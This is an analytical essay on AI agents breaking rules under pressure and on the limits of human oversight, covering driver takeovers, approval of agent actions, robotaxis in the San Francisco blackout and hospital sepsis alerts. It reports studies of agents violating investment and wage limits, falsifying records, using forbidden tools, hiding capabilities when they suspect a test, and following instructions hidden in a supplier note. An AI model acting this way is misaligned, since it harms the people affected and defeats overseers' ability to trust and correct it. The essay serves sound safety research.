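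The Tokyo case is better evidence of a problem with priorities. When the researchers removed the urgency but kept the same dead end, the agent apologised and explained that no permitted route was available, so it could recognise the rule and follow it. However, this is one illustrative case, and the agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its decision.

Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations didn't help. Its rule compliance fell by 18.0 percentage points under pressure, compared with 16.6 without the check. Another design withheld signs of urgency and tool failure from the part of the agent that makes decisions. This reduced Gemini's fall from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. The design could also lead to worse decisions in an emergency, because a planner that receives no information about a waiting ambulance can't take the delay into account.

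### Targets that no legal action can meet

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated economies, where they traded, set wages and prices, and advised customers. In some of the 828 cases, a user asked the agent to break a rule, and in others a simulated manager or client pushed it to. In the rest, nobody asked for a violation and the agent just had a target to meet. Even in these cases, 10.1% to 29.5% of actions broke a rule, depending on the model. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action. For example, an agent that does nothing in 40 of 100 cases, breaks a rule in 15 and complies in 45 has a violation rate of 15 ÷ 60 = 25%.

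All eight models tested as investment agents refused every time a user asked them to exceed the limit on a risky holding, but two of them broke it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target for returns and no such request. Perhaps these two gave the target priority over the limit. But a request to exceed a limit also draws attention to it, so they may have overlooked the limit when nobody mentioned breaking it, which would be a capability failure.

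A longer test with a control group gives clearer evidence. Agents worked for 30 periods, and their target rose every ten periods. In the control group, the target stayed the same, and no investment agent broke the limit. With rising targets, all eight models complied for the first ten periods. The second target was higher than any permitted trade could reach, and on average 87.5% of trades then broke the limit. Seven models went from full compliance to a violation rate of at least 90% in a single step, so a supervisor waiting for a gradual rise in violations would have had no warning.

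The separate cases didn't predict how GPT-5.4 would behave under rising targets. Across all the separate cases that tested numerical limits and similar rules, it broke the rule only 3.5% of the time, but with rising targets it broke the investment limit in every trade of the last 20 periods.

Ling and colleagues attribute the violations to the incentive rather than to a lack of ability, because the same agents complied when the target was achievable. That is reasonable, but the agents' goal came from the people who set the target. In the wage-setting test, the legal minimum was 2,320 yuan and the final target was 2,200. Five models paid less than the minimum, and three kept to the law and missed the target. The five models' violations are closer to goal misspecification than to the goal misgeneralization of the CoinRun agent.

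### Pressure that has little effect

Higher stakes don't always lead to more violations. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran about 39,000 tests on seven openly available models. They looked for three kinds of misconduct: falsifying a record, using a tool that the instructions warned against, and deliberately giving wrong answers. They changed one condition at a time to separate the effects of pressure (a change in what the model stood to gain or lose) from other influences.

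Pressure had mixed effects, and some forms of it were associated with less misconduct. Two other conditions had more consistent effects. Hinting that the organisation preferred a different version of the facts raised the average share of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, models used the risky tool more often when the normal tool had failed permanently than when they could wait and try it again. Without these conditions, the same models reported accurately and mostly used the normal tool, so inability probably does not explain the misconduct.

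These results don't necessarily contradict the other two studies. In the studies by Jiang and Tang and by Ling and colleagues, agents facing higher stakes often also had no permitted way to succeed. The evidence that lacking a permitted way to succeed leads to violations is stronger than the evidence that urgency alone does. Urgency did make a difference in the Tokyo example, but neither version gave the agent a permitted way to succeed.

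A city-wide emergency can cut off power, phones and records, simultaneously blocking many of the permitted ways to complete a task. Agents may therefore need an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished, such as waiting or handing it to a person, comparable to a safe default state for a car.

### Models that suspect a test

Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested, and a medical question with four lettered answers looks a lot like an exam question. But a model may suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently.

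How far evaluation awareness distorts a result depends on four numbers. Let $a$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and $b$ the share of real cases in which it does. Let $r_s$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $r_n$ its failure rate when it doesn't. If real and test cases are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{failure rate in tests} - \text{failure rate in use} = (a-b)\,(r_s - r_n).$$

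Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of test cases and 10% of real ones. If it fails 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 20% of the time when it isn't, it would fail in about 2% of test cases and 18% of real ones. This illustrates the usual worry that a model behaves well because it expects someone to be checking.

Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. A model that thinks a nuclear crisis is a game may launch a strike because nobody can get hurt. If it failed 20% of the time when it suspected a test and 1% otherwise, its failure rate would be 19% in the test and 3% in use. Payne's results could be too alarming for this reason. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but the models may not have treated the scenario as real.

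A third problem with tests of ability is that a model may hide what it can do. When Qi and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated, the models tended to create false records and use the risky tool less often. Their accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects also tended to fall relative to harmless ones. The first two changes make a model look safer than it is in use, and the third makes it look less capable of causing harm. All three effects were weak, perhaps because awareness of being tested matters little, or because many of the models already suspected a test.

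Analyzing only the cases where a model shows no suspicion that it is being tested can leave very little data. If the model is suspicious in 95% of 400 cases, 20 remain. Even if it passes all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%. Those 20 are also not a random sample, since something about them made the model less suspicious. Real incidents aren't staged, but researchers can't rerun them with one condition changed.

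Simulated emergencies may be especially hard to pass off as real. Urgent deadlines and impending disasters are common in safety tests but rare in ordinary use, so a model could take them as signs of a test. It might then mistake a real crisis for a test too. That would make $b$ high and bring test results closer to behavior in a crisis, but the actions of a model that treated the crisis as a game would affect real people. Estimating $b$ would require records of how models reasoned during real emergencies.

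## How quickly people can take over from an automated system

In the off-switch game, a crisis can cut how long it is worth waiting for a person's answer from minutes to seconds. The best measurements of how fast people respond come from cars with *conditional automation*. These cars drive themselves while the driver reads or plays a game, but signal the driver to take over in situations they can't handle.

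Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers between automated cars and their drivers. They measure *takeover time* from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

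Some drivers take much longer than these averages. Suppose nine drivers out of ten take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9. The average is 2.7 seconds, but a warning of 7 seconds, more than twice the average, is still too short for one driver in ten. Experiments with distracted drivers commonly use a 7-second warning. Recommendations from the studies in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the scenario, the drivers and what the researchers counted as a good takeover.

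Drivers who get too little warning respond quickly but badly, and some overreact. If the request to take over comes too early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that takeovers first improve and then worsen as the warning gets longer. Nobody has measured this pattern yet, and they expect only a moderate decline from overly long warnings, mostly in comfort and efficiency, so a warning that is too short looks more dangerous than one that is too long.

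### Touching the wheel and driving well

Getting one's hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex, and the time it takes varies little between scenarios. Driving well again takes much longer. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers in a driving simulator. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone, and the car sounded its alarm five seconds before the automation became unavailable. Starting from the moment the driver took control, the researchers looked for the point at which each measurement stopped changing:

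| Measurement | Time after taking control |
|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | about 2 seconds |
| Pupil size, a sign of mental load | about 6 seconds |
| Steering | about 8 seconds |
| Speed | 8 to 10 seconds |
| Heart rate | more than 10 seconds |

Adding the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds to the 8 seconds for steering gives about 11 seconds from the alarm to steady driving. The sum is rough because the two figures come from different experiments, but it is about twice the warning these drivers had.

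It is harder to measure how long drivers take to understand the situation. In one experiment that Gruden and colleagues cite, drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. In another, drivers were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. A third team asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully able to drive, and they took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. In another study, some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as a successful takeover by the usual definition, but then did nothing more to avoid the collision.

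Most of these results come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people know that a request to take over is coming. Drivers on a real road may be more careful or less prepared, so they could take over faster or slower than drivers in a simulator.

### Half a second of warning

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with two real crashes of cars whose drivers were supposed to watch the road throughout. In one, the system stopped steering without warning 2.4 seconds before the car hit a guardrail at a motorway exit. The driver reacted 0.75 seconds before the impact.

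The researchers then tested two cars of this type on a closed track. In fast bends the cars sometimes drifted out of their lane, and the lane-departure warning came only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before they crossed the line. Neither car prompted the driver to take over. Each also switched off its lane-keeping as it gave the warning, just when the driver needed it. On a straight road at 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. The researchers suggest that the software had never been trained on overturned vehicles, which would make missing one a failure on an unfamiliar input.

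The researchers propose minimum warnings of 1.87 seconds for steering problems and 4.12 seconds for obstacles. Both figures seem too low. When the car missed an obstacle, the test drivers took control an average of 1.40 seconds before a collision, and the researchers treat this as a professional driver's limit. For obstacles, they add the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which makes no allowance for slower drivers. For steering, they add 0.47 seconds, which is the warning one of the cars gave rather than the time a driver needs. The resulting 1.87 seconds is shorter than the average takeover time alone. The two test drivers were also young, experienced and fully briefed.

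### Why rare failures weaken the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." When a machine takes over routine work, the people supervising it lose the experience they would need to step in when it fails. Later researchers added that people monitor reliable systems less closely. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue that a software agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

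An overseer may get little practice at handling failures if they are rare. Someone who reviews 50 actions a day, 250 days a year, reviews 12,500 actions a year. That person would encounter a failure about once a month if one action in 1,000 is wrong, but only once every eight years on average if one in 100,000 is wrong.

Recent experiments support the part of Bainbridge's argument about attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that the available checks didn't catch, and sometimes contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. People readily found the defects that caused visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the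 defect or misread evidence that revealed it.

Working developers take similar shortcuts. Some treat passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct, as Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Others assume that an agent will follow its plan, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). These habits save time on ordinary days but fail when an agent with the wrong goal passes every test that its developers thought of.

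The evidence on trust and skill is thinner. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said they checked an AI tool's work at first but stopped once it had done well. Another said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". These accounts fit Bainbridge's argument, but they don't show how much skill people lose or how fast. Results from driving are mixed. Gruden and colleagues cite one study in which drivers took over less well after longer automated drives. Another study they cite found no difference in performance after 5 minutes and after 20, although drivers took longer to look back at the road after 20.

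### Approving what an agent is about to do

Many software agents pause before a consequential action and ask a person to approve it. The person doesn't have to take over in a hurry, because nothing happens until they answer. Even so, people approve many actions they should refuse.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoices into a file. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file. Four groups saw different amounts of evidence:

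| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

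Showing reviewers more evidence roughly halved their errors and doubled the time they took. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had unusually good reason to be suspicious because half the requests they saw were unsafe. People may do worse in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless.

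In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these unrequested actions, spending about 8 seconds on each decision. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In total, this group let 60% of the unrequested actions go ahead.

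Not all of these approvals were mistakes. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. But about a third of those who approved each action separately also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Both experiments were too short to show *approval fatigue*, the decline in care after many requests. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, told reporters that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. This is one executive's experience, but reports from users are consistent with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those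 the user had switched on automatic approval. Without it, users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. At 33 seconds each, 200 careful answers would take nearly two hours.

Supervision sometimes protects people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised an agent that used websites for them, and in 14 of 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for manipulative designs. However, they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen.

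### Checking advice under time pressure

Some AI systems only advise, and a person makes the decision. Wrong advice misleads people even when they have time to think. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label were wrong 66% of the time, and online crowd workers who saw only the label were wrong 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions.

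Time pressure seems to make this worse in some settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found that people relied on AI advice significantly more when they were short of time, although bias towards the AI was not their main source of error. Higher stakes may not help. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer when more was at stake, yet tended to defer more to wrong advice.

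*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, reviews earlier experiments with seemingly conflicting results. In one, people with less time stuck to the AI's recommendation, while in another they were less likely to accept it. The first group saw the recommendation at the start, but the second had already made their own decision. This may explain the difference, since people in a hurry may keep whichever answer came first. If so, a doctor who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's advice is less likely to be misled by a wrong recommendation, but also less likely to benefit from a right one.

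### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to override and stop the system, understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. According to the text on the European Commission's page, the oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

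Providers don't have to comply with this article of the Act yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. These dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable updated in October 2026.

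Article 14 sets no response time. Drivers' takeover times are only an analogy for the oversight it requires, but they suggest that some of its duties are much easier to meet than others. Pressing a stop button in response to an alarm is like a driver's first touch of the brake, which takes about 3 seconds on average. Interpreting an output correctly and deciding to override it requires understanding the situation, which took drivers more like 10 to 30 seconds. If harm follows 5 seconds after the first alarm, a typical overseer could stop the system but probably couldn't make an informed decision about whether to stop it.

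Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they weren't checking the AI's work, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. In the experiment, people who missed defects felt confident, so a reminder about bias might not have seemed relevant to them.

A provider could therefore supply a stop button, a trained overseer and a warning about bias, and still leave nobody able to act in time. The word "effectively" gives regulators grounds to object, since oversight that comes after the harm isn't effective. Technical standards could make this concrete by requiring providers to measure how many overseers, including the slow ones, respond correctly within the time budget. As of October 2026, one of these standards had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

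### Which remedies help

Earlier warnings help only if the system recognises the problem early. At 120 km/h, giving a driver 20 seconds of warning means detecting the problem from about 670 metres away. The cars that Li and colleagues tested never recognised the overturned vehicle. A system that warns earlier will also warn more often about problems that resolve themselves, and overseers may learn to ignore the warnings.

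An *adaptive time budget* adjusts the warning to the person. Liang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}.$$

Cameras can detect whether a driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free, which are the best-established predictors of takeover time. In the studies the review compares, the recommended buffer averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds, so most of the buffer is for what happens after the driver touches the controls. The emergency limits the time available, and a designer can't extend it by predicting that the driver will be slow, but slowing the car can. A car 150 metres from an obstacle has 5 seconds at 30 metres per second and 10 seconds at half that speed, ignoring the distance it covers while braking.

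Practice drills give overseers more failures to learn from. If a company planted one harmless fake failure a week in an overseer's work, that person would handle about 50 a year instead of one every eight years. Passi and Singh ask companies to give overseers training, time and authority, but they don't test whether drills work. Drills also have to resemble real failures, because someone who practises only on failures that trigger an alarm gets no better at noticing ones that don't.

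The case for automatic safe default states is strongest when time is shortest, because they don't depend on anyone's reaction. Two studies that Gruden and colleagues cite found situations in which drivers could hardly ever regain steady control, and recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver. The equivalent for a software agent is to block an action until someone has checked it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from and sorts actions into allowed, forbidden and unknown. When it blocked both forbidden and unknown actions, the share of test runs in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Unlike human reviewers, the monitor isn't affected by fatigue, though its results can't be compared directly with their error rates because the tests differed.

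Somebody still has to write down beforehand what such a block forbids. In Yan's experiment, people chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules, perhaps because they could imagine exceptions. A default that stops everything unusual would also stop many useful actions in an emergency.

### From drivers to supervisors of software

There is no obvious reason for the gap between a first response and real understanding to exist only in cars, but its length in seconds may be different elsewhere. A driver who hears an alarm looks up at the road and performs a task practised for years, while someone supervising a software agent may have to read a record of what it has done, written in terms they don't use.

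That record can be long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to answer a trivial question: which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Live monitoring is harder because the agents continue to act while the supervisor reads. An agent that takes one action per second would take 33 more actions in the time people needed for one careful approval.

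People supervising software often have more time to respond than drivers do, because an agent can pause before it sends a payment or deletes a file, while a car at speed can't stop and wait for its driver. The agent's delay may also do little harm. Robotaxis that stop and ask a remote worker for help fall between these two cases.

Drivers have an advantage too, because they can finish the journey by hand once they take control. But someone who stops an agent halfway through reorganising a company's files has to find out which files it has already moved before they can safely do anything else.

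## Robotaxis and hospital alarms in real emergencies

A driver who has to take over from an automated car typically touches the controls within about 3 seconds, and has only that car to watch. Robotaxis get help from remote workers, who divide their attention among a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up with the cars' requests for help.

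### The San Francisco blackout

When a Waymo car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, it waits at the junction until the answer comes. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described the day as follows:

- *Noon:* The first signals go dark. For several hours the cars cross such junctions without notable trouble.
- *About 3 p.m.:* Waymo begins to bring some cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
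- *About 5 p.m.:* Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and answers slow down. Some cars remain at dark junctions and add to the congestion.
- *About 5.55 p.m.:* Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve the car. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted stops rather than cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is nearly twice the number of cars.

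Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, that is fewer than one for every four crossings, so the cars could handle a dark signal most of the time.

The exceptions did serious harm. According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The streets were gridlocked, so the ambulance might have lost some of that time anyway.

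City staff also struggled to reach the company. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, compared this with the 30 seconds the law requires. Mayor Daniel Lurie reached Waymo's chief executive by phone and asked for the cars to leave the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

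### How the queue formed

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Koopman called it an "operational management failure", because too many cars needed help at once.

A small calculation with invented figures shows how quickly such a queue builds up. Suppose the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. After 20 minutes,

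$$\text{backlog} = (90-60)\times 20 = 600 \text{ requests}, \qquad \text{wait for a new request} = \frac{600}{60} = 10 \text{ minutes}.$$

The staff work at full speed throughout the surge and take no longer than usual on each answer. If requests fall to 30 a minute after the surge, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

In a real fleet the queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If 900 cars each ask for help every ten minutes while they are moving, they send 90 requests a minute at first. Once 300 cars are waiting, the other 600 send 60 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer. But a third of the fleet is then stationary, and each car that asks for help waits five minutes for an answer.

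On an ordinary day, the same staff would look more than sufficient. If each car needs help once every 50 minutes, at unrelated moments, the fleet sends 18 requests a minute on average, which uses a third of the staff's capacity. Chance alone seldom pushes the rate above 30. The rate stays this steady only when the cars have separate problems. A power failure affects every car, so they all request help more often at the same time. In the example, a fivefold increase brings the rate to 90 requests a minute, which exceeds the staff's capacity and creates a permanent queue.

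Outsiders can't repeat this calculation with real figures because seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Seventy people who each spend 70 seconds on a request could answer 60 requests a minute, so the invented capacity is plausible.

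The order in which staff answer requests can also affect delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, the second car in a line may get permission to move while the car in front of it is still waiting. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. At the hearing, Waymo said that it had since introduced a form of triage.

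More remote staff would shorten the wait but wouldn't ensure correct answers. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject remote workers' advice.

### Why stopping was not a safe default

It is reasonable for one car to wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out if an answer from a person is likely within seconds. Waiting avoids the risk of crossing at the wrong moment, and other drivers can go round the car. When dozens of cars wait, they block buses, fire engines and each other. In the terms of the off-switch game, the blackout made people slower to answer and made waiting for them more harmful.

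The industry calls a safe default state a *minimal risk condition*. Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, which a car would not meet if it simply paused in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. On that view, a system that does this while it waits for help arguably belongs in level 3, a lower class of automation than the level 4 that robotaxi companies aim for.

Several companies told the senator's office that their cars typically pull off the road if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Waymo's filing describes cars that waited at the junction until they got an answer. A time limit might have helped. For example, after a minute without an answer, a car could pull over, or treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if it had a clear view. Both options carry some risk, and pulling over requires empty kerb space.

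Waymo had the authority and the technical means to stop the service at any time, but it acted about 55 minutes after the surge began. Koopman thinks it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. The first reason is partly convincing, since the blackout had also disrupted trains, and passengers left at the kerb would have had few other ways home. But it doesn't explain why Waymo didn't refuse new rides earlier and finish the ones under way.

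### Software changes and new restrictions in 2026

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo director told the hearing cars in a marked region don't need to send these requests.

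In the illustration, halving the number of requests from 90 to 45 a minute would prevent the queue without new staff. But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks, because nobody can correct a car that misjudges a dark junction and doesn't send a request.

These changes came within six weeks, which is fast for a repair but far too late to help on the evening of the outage. They are also better suited to another blackout than to a different kind of emergency, since a map of districts without power won't help a car on a street full of rubble. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Smart Cities Dive reported that the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author had already proposed that regulators require robotaxi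 companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

On 1 March, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to Futurism. In June, Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis had obstructed first responders. Companies there will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

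The next month the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned that an automated vehicle that can't interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public. It told companies to present solutions at meetings by the end of July. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that leaders of emergency services had complained to the regulator that driverless fleets, especially Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding".

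Some Waymo cars also drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, and in June the company recalled thousands of cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

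California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also cited a car that tried to pass a rolling police road block. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions.

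Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had made Waymo halt them in California. The company's two recalls of 20 November, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars at the junctions had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to.

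California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. It keeps the cars away from freeway closures while engineers work on how the software interprets a closed lane. Regulators can impose such a restriction in a day, whereas the fault was still there five months after the first recall. Nobody could have imposed a similar restriction in time for the blackout, because it affected streets where the cars were already driving.

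### Weighing rare failures against the crash record

At the March hearing, Waymo's head of government relations for California said that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death per mile than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller reduction would prevent many injuries.

Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of state data, gives 7.1 collisions per 100,000 Waymo trips in California in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 260 in 3.7 million trips. There is no comparable figure for human drivers, so this rate can't confirm the 88%. The quarter includes the blackout, but collision counts leave out cars that block an ambulance without hitting anything.

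The crash record therefore largely leaves out two of the problems of 2026. It doesn't measure delays to emergency services, and it provides little evidence about freeways because Waymo describes its published comparison with human drivers as one for surface streets.

The record also contains very few emergencies. By the time of the blackout, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. That is strong evidence about common kinds of crash, but a blackout provides only about one observation of how the fleet copes, however many cars it stops. If a fleet operates for 1,000 days without a city-wide failure, its record is still consistent, by the rule of three, with an average of one such failure every 333 days.

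On this evidence, the crashes avoided on ordinary days probably outweigh the harm done on one December evening. The blackout is a poor argument for replacing robotaxis with human drivers, but a better one for restricting them in particular situations. For example, barring the cars from freeways would keep most of the benefit Waymo has demonstrated, because that benefit comes from surface streets.

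### A sepsis alarm when the patients changed

Hospitals had a similar experience in 2020. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system, gives each patient a sepsis risk score and alerts staff when the score is high.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after each hospital group's first case of COVID-19, with at most one alert per patient per day:

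| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients and 43% more alerts than three weeks before it. Daily alerts had stayed between 863 and 983 in the eight weeks before the first case, so the increase was too large and too well timed to be ordinary variation.

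The cause of the rise is harder to identify. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were gone. That alone would raise the *share* of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. If none of the patients who left had an alert, the original 953 alerts would come from 6,634 patients, or 14%. The remaining rise from 14% to 21% must come from new patients or from higher scores among those who stayed.

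Those scores may have been right. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. A correct alert could still be unhelpful, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. The count shows that the model produced more alerts during the crisis, but not that its predictions got worse.

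A control group of hospitals that cancelled operations but had few COVID-19 patients would have helped separate these explanations. However, the disease, the cancellations and the strain on staff arrived almost together everywhere. The San Francisco blackout also lacks a control group, since nobody can observe the same evening without robotaxis. Both cases are good evidence that a failure or an overload can happen, but weaker evidence about its cause or how often it will recur.

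Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% in the second week, after two months at 9% or 10%, so staff might have noticed the problem sooner with an automatic count. Most of the time taken to correct the problem went on noticing it and deciding what to do, since switching off an alarm is quick.

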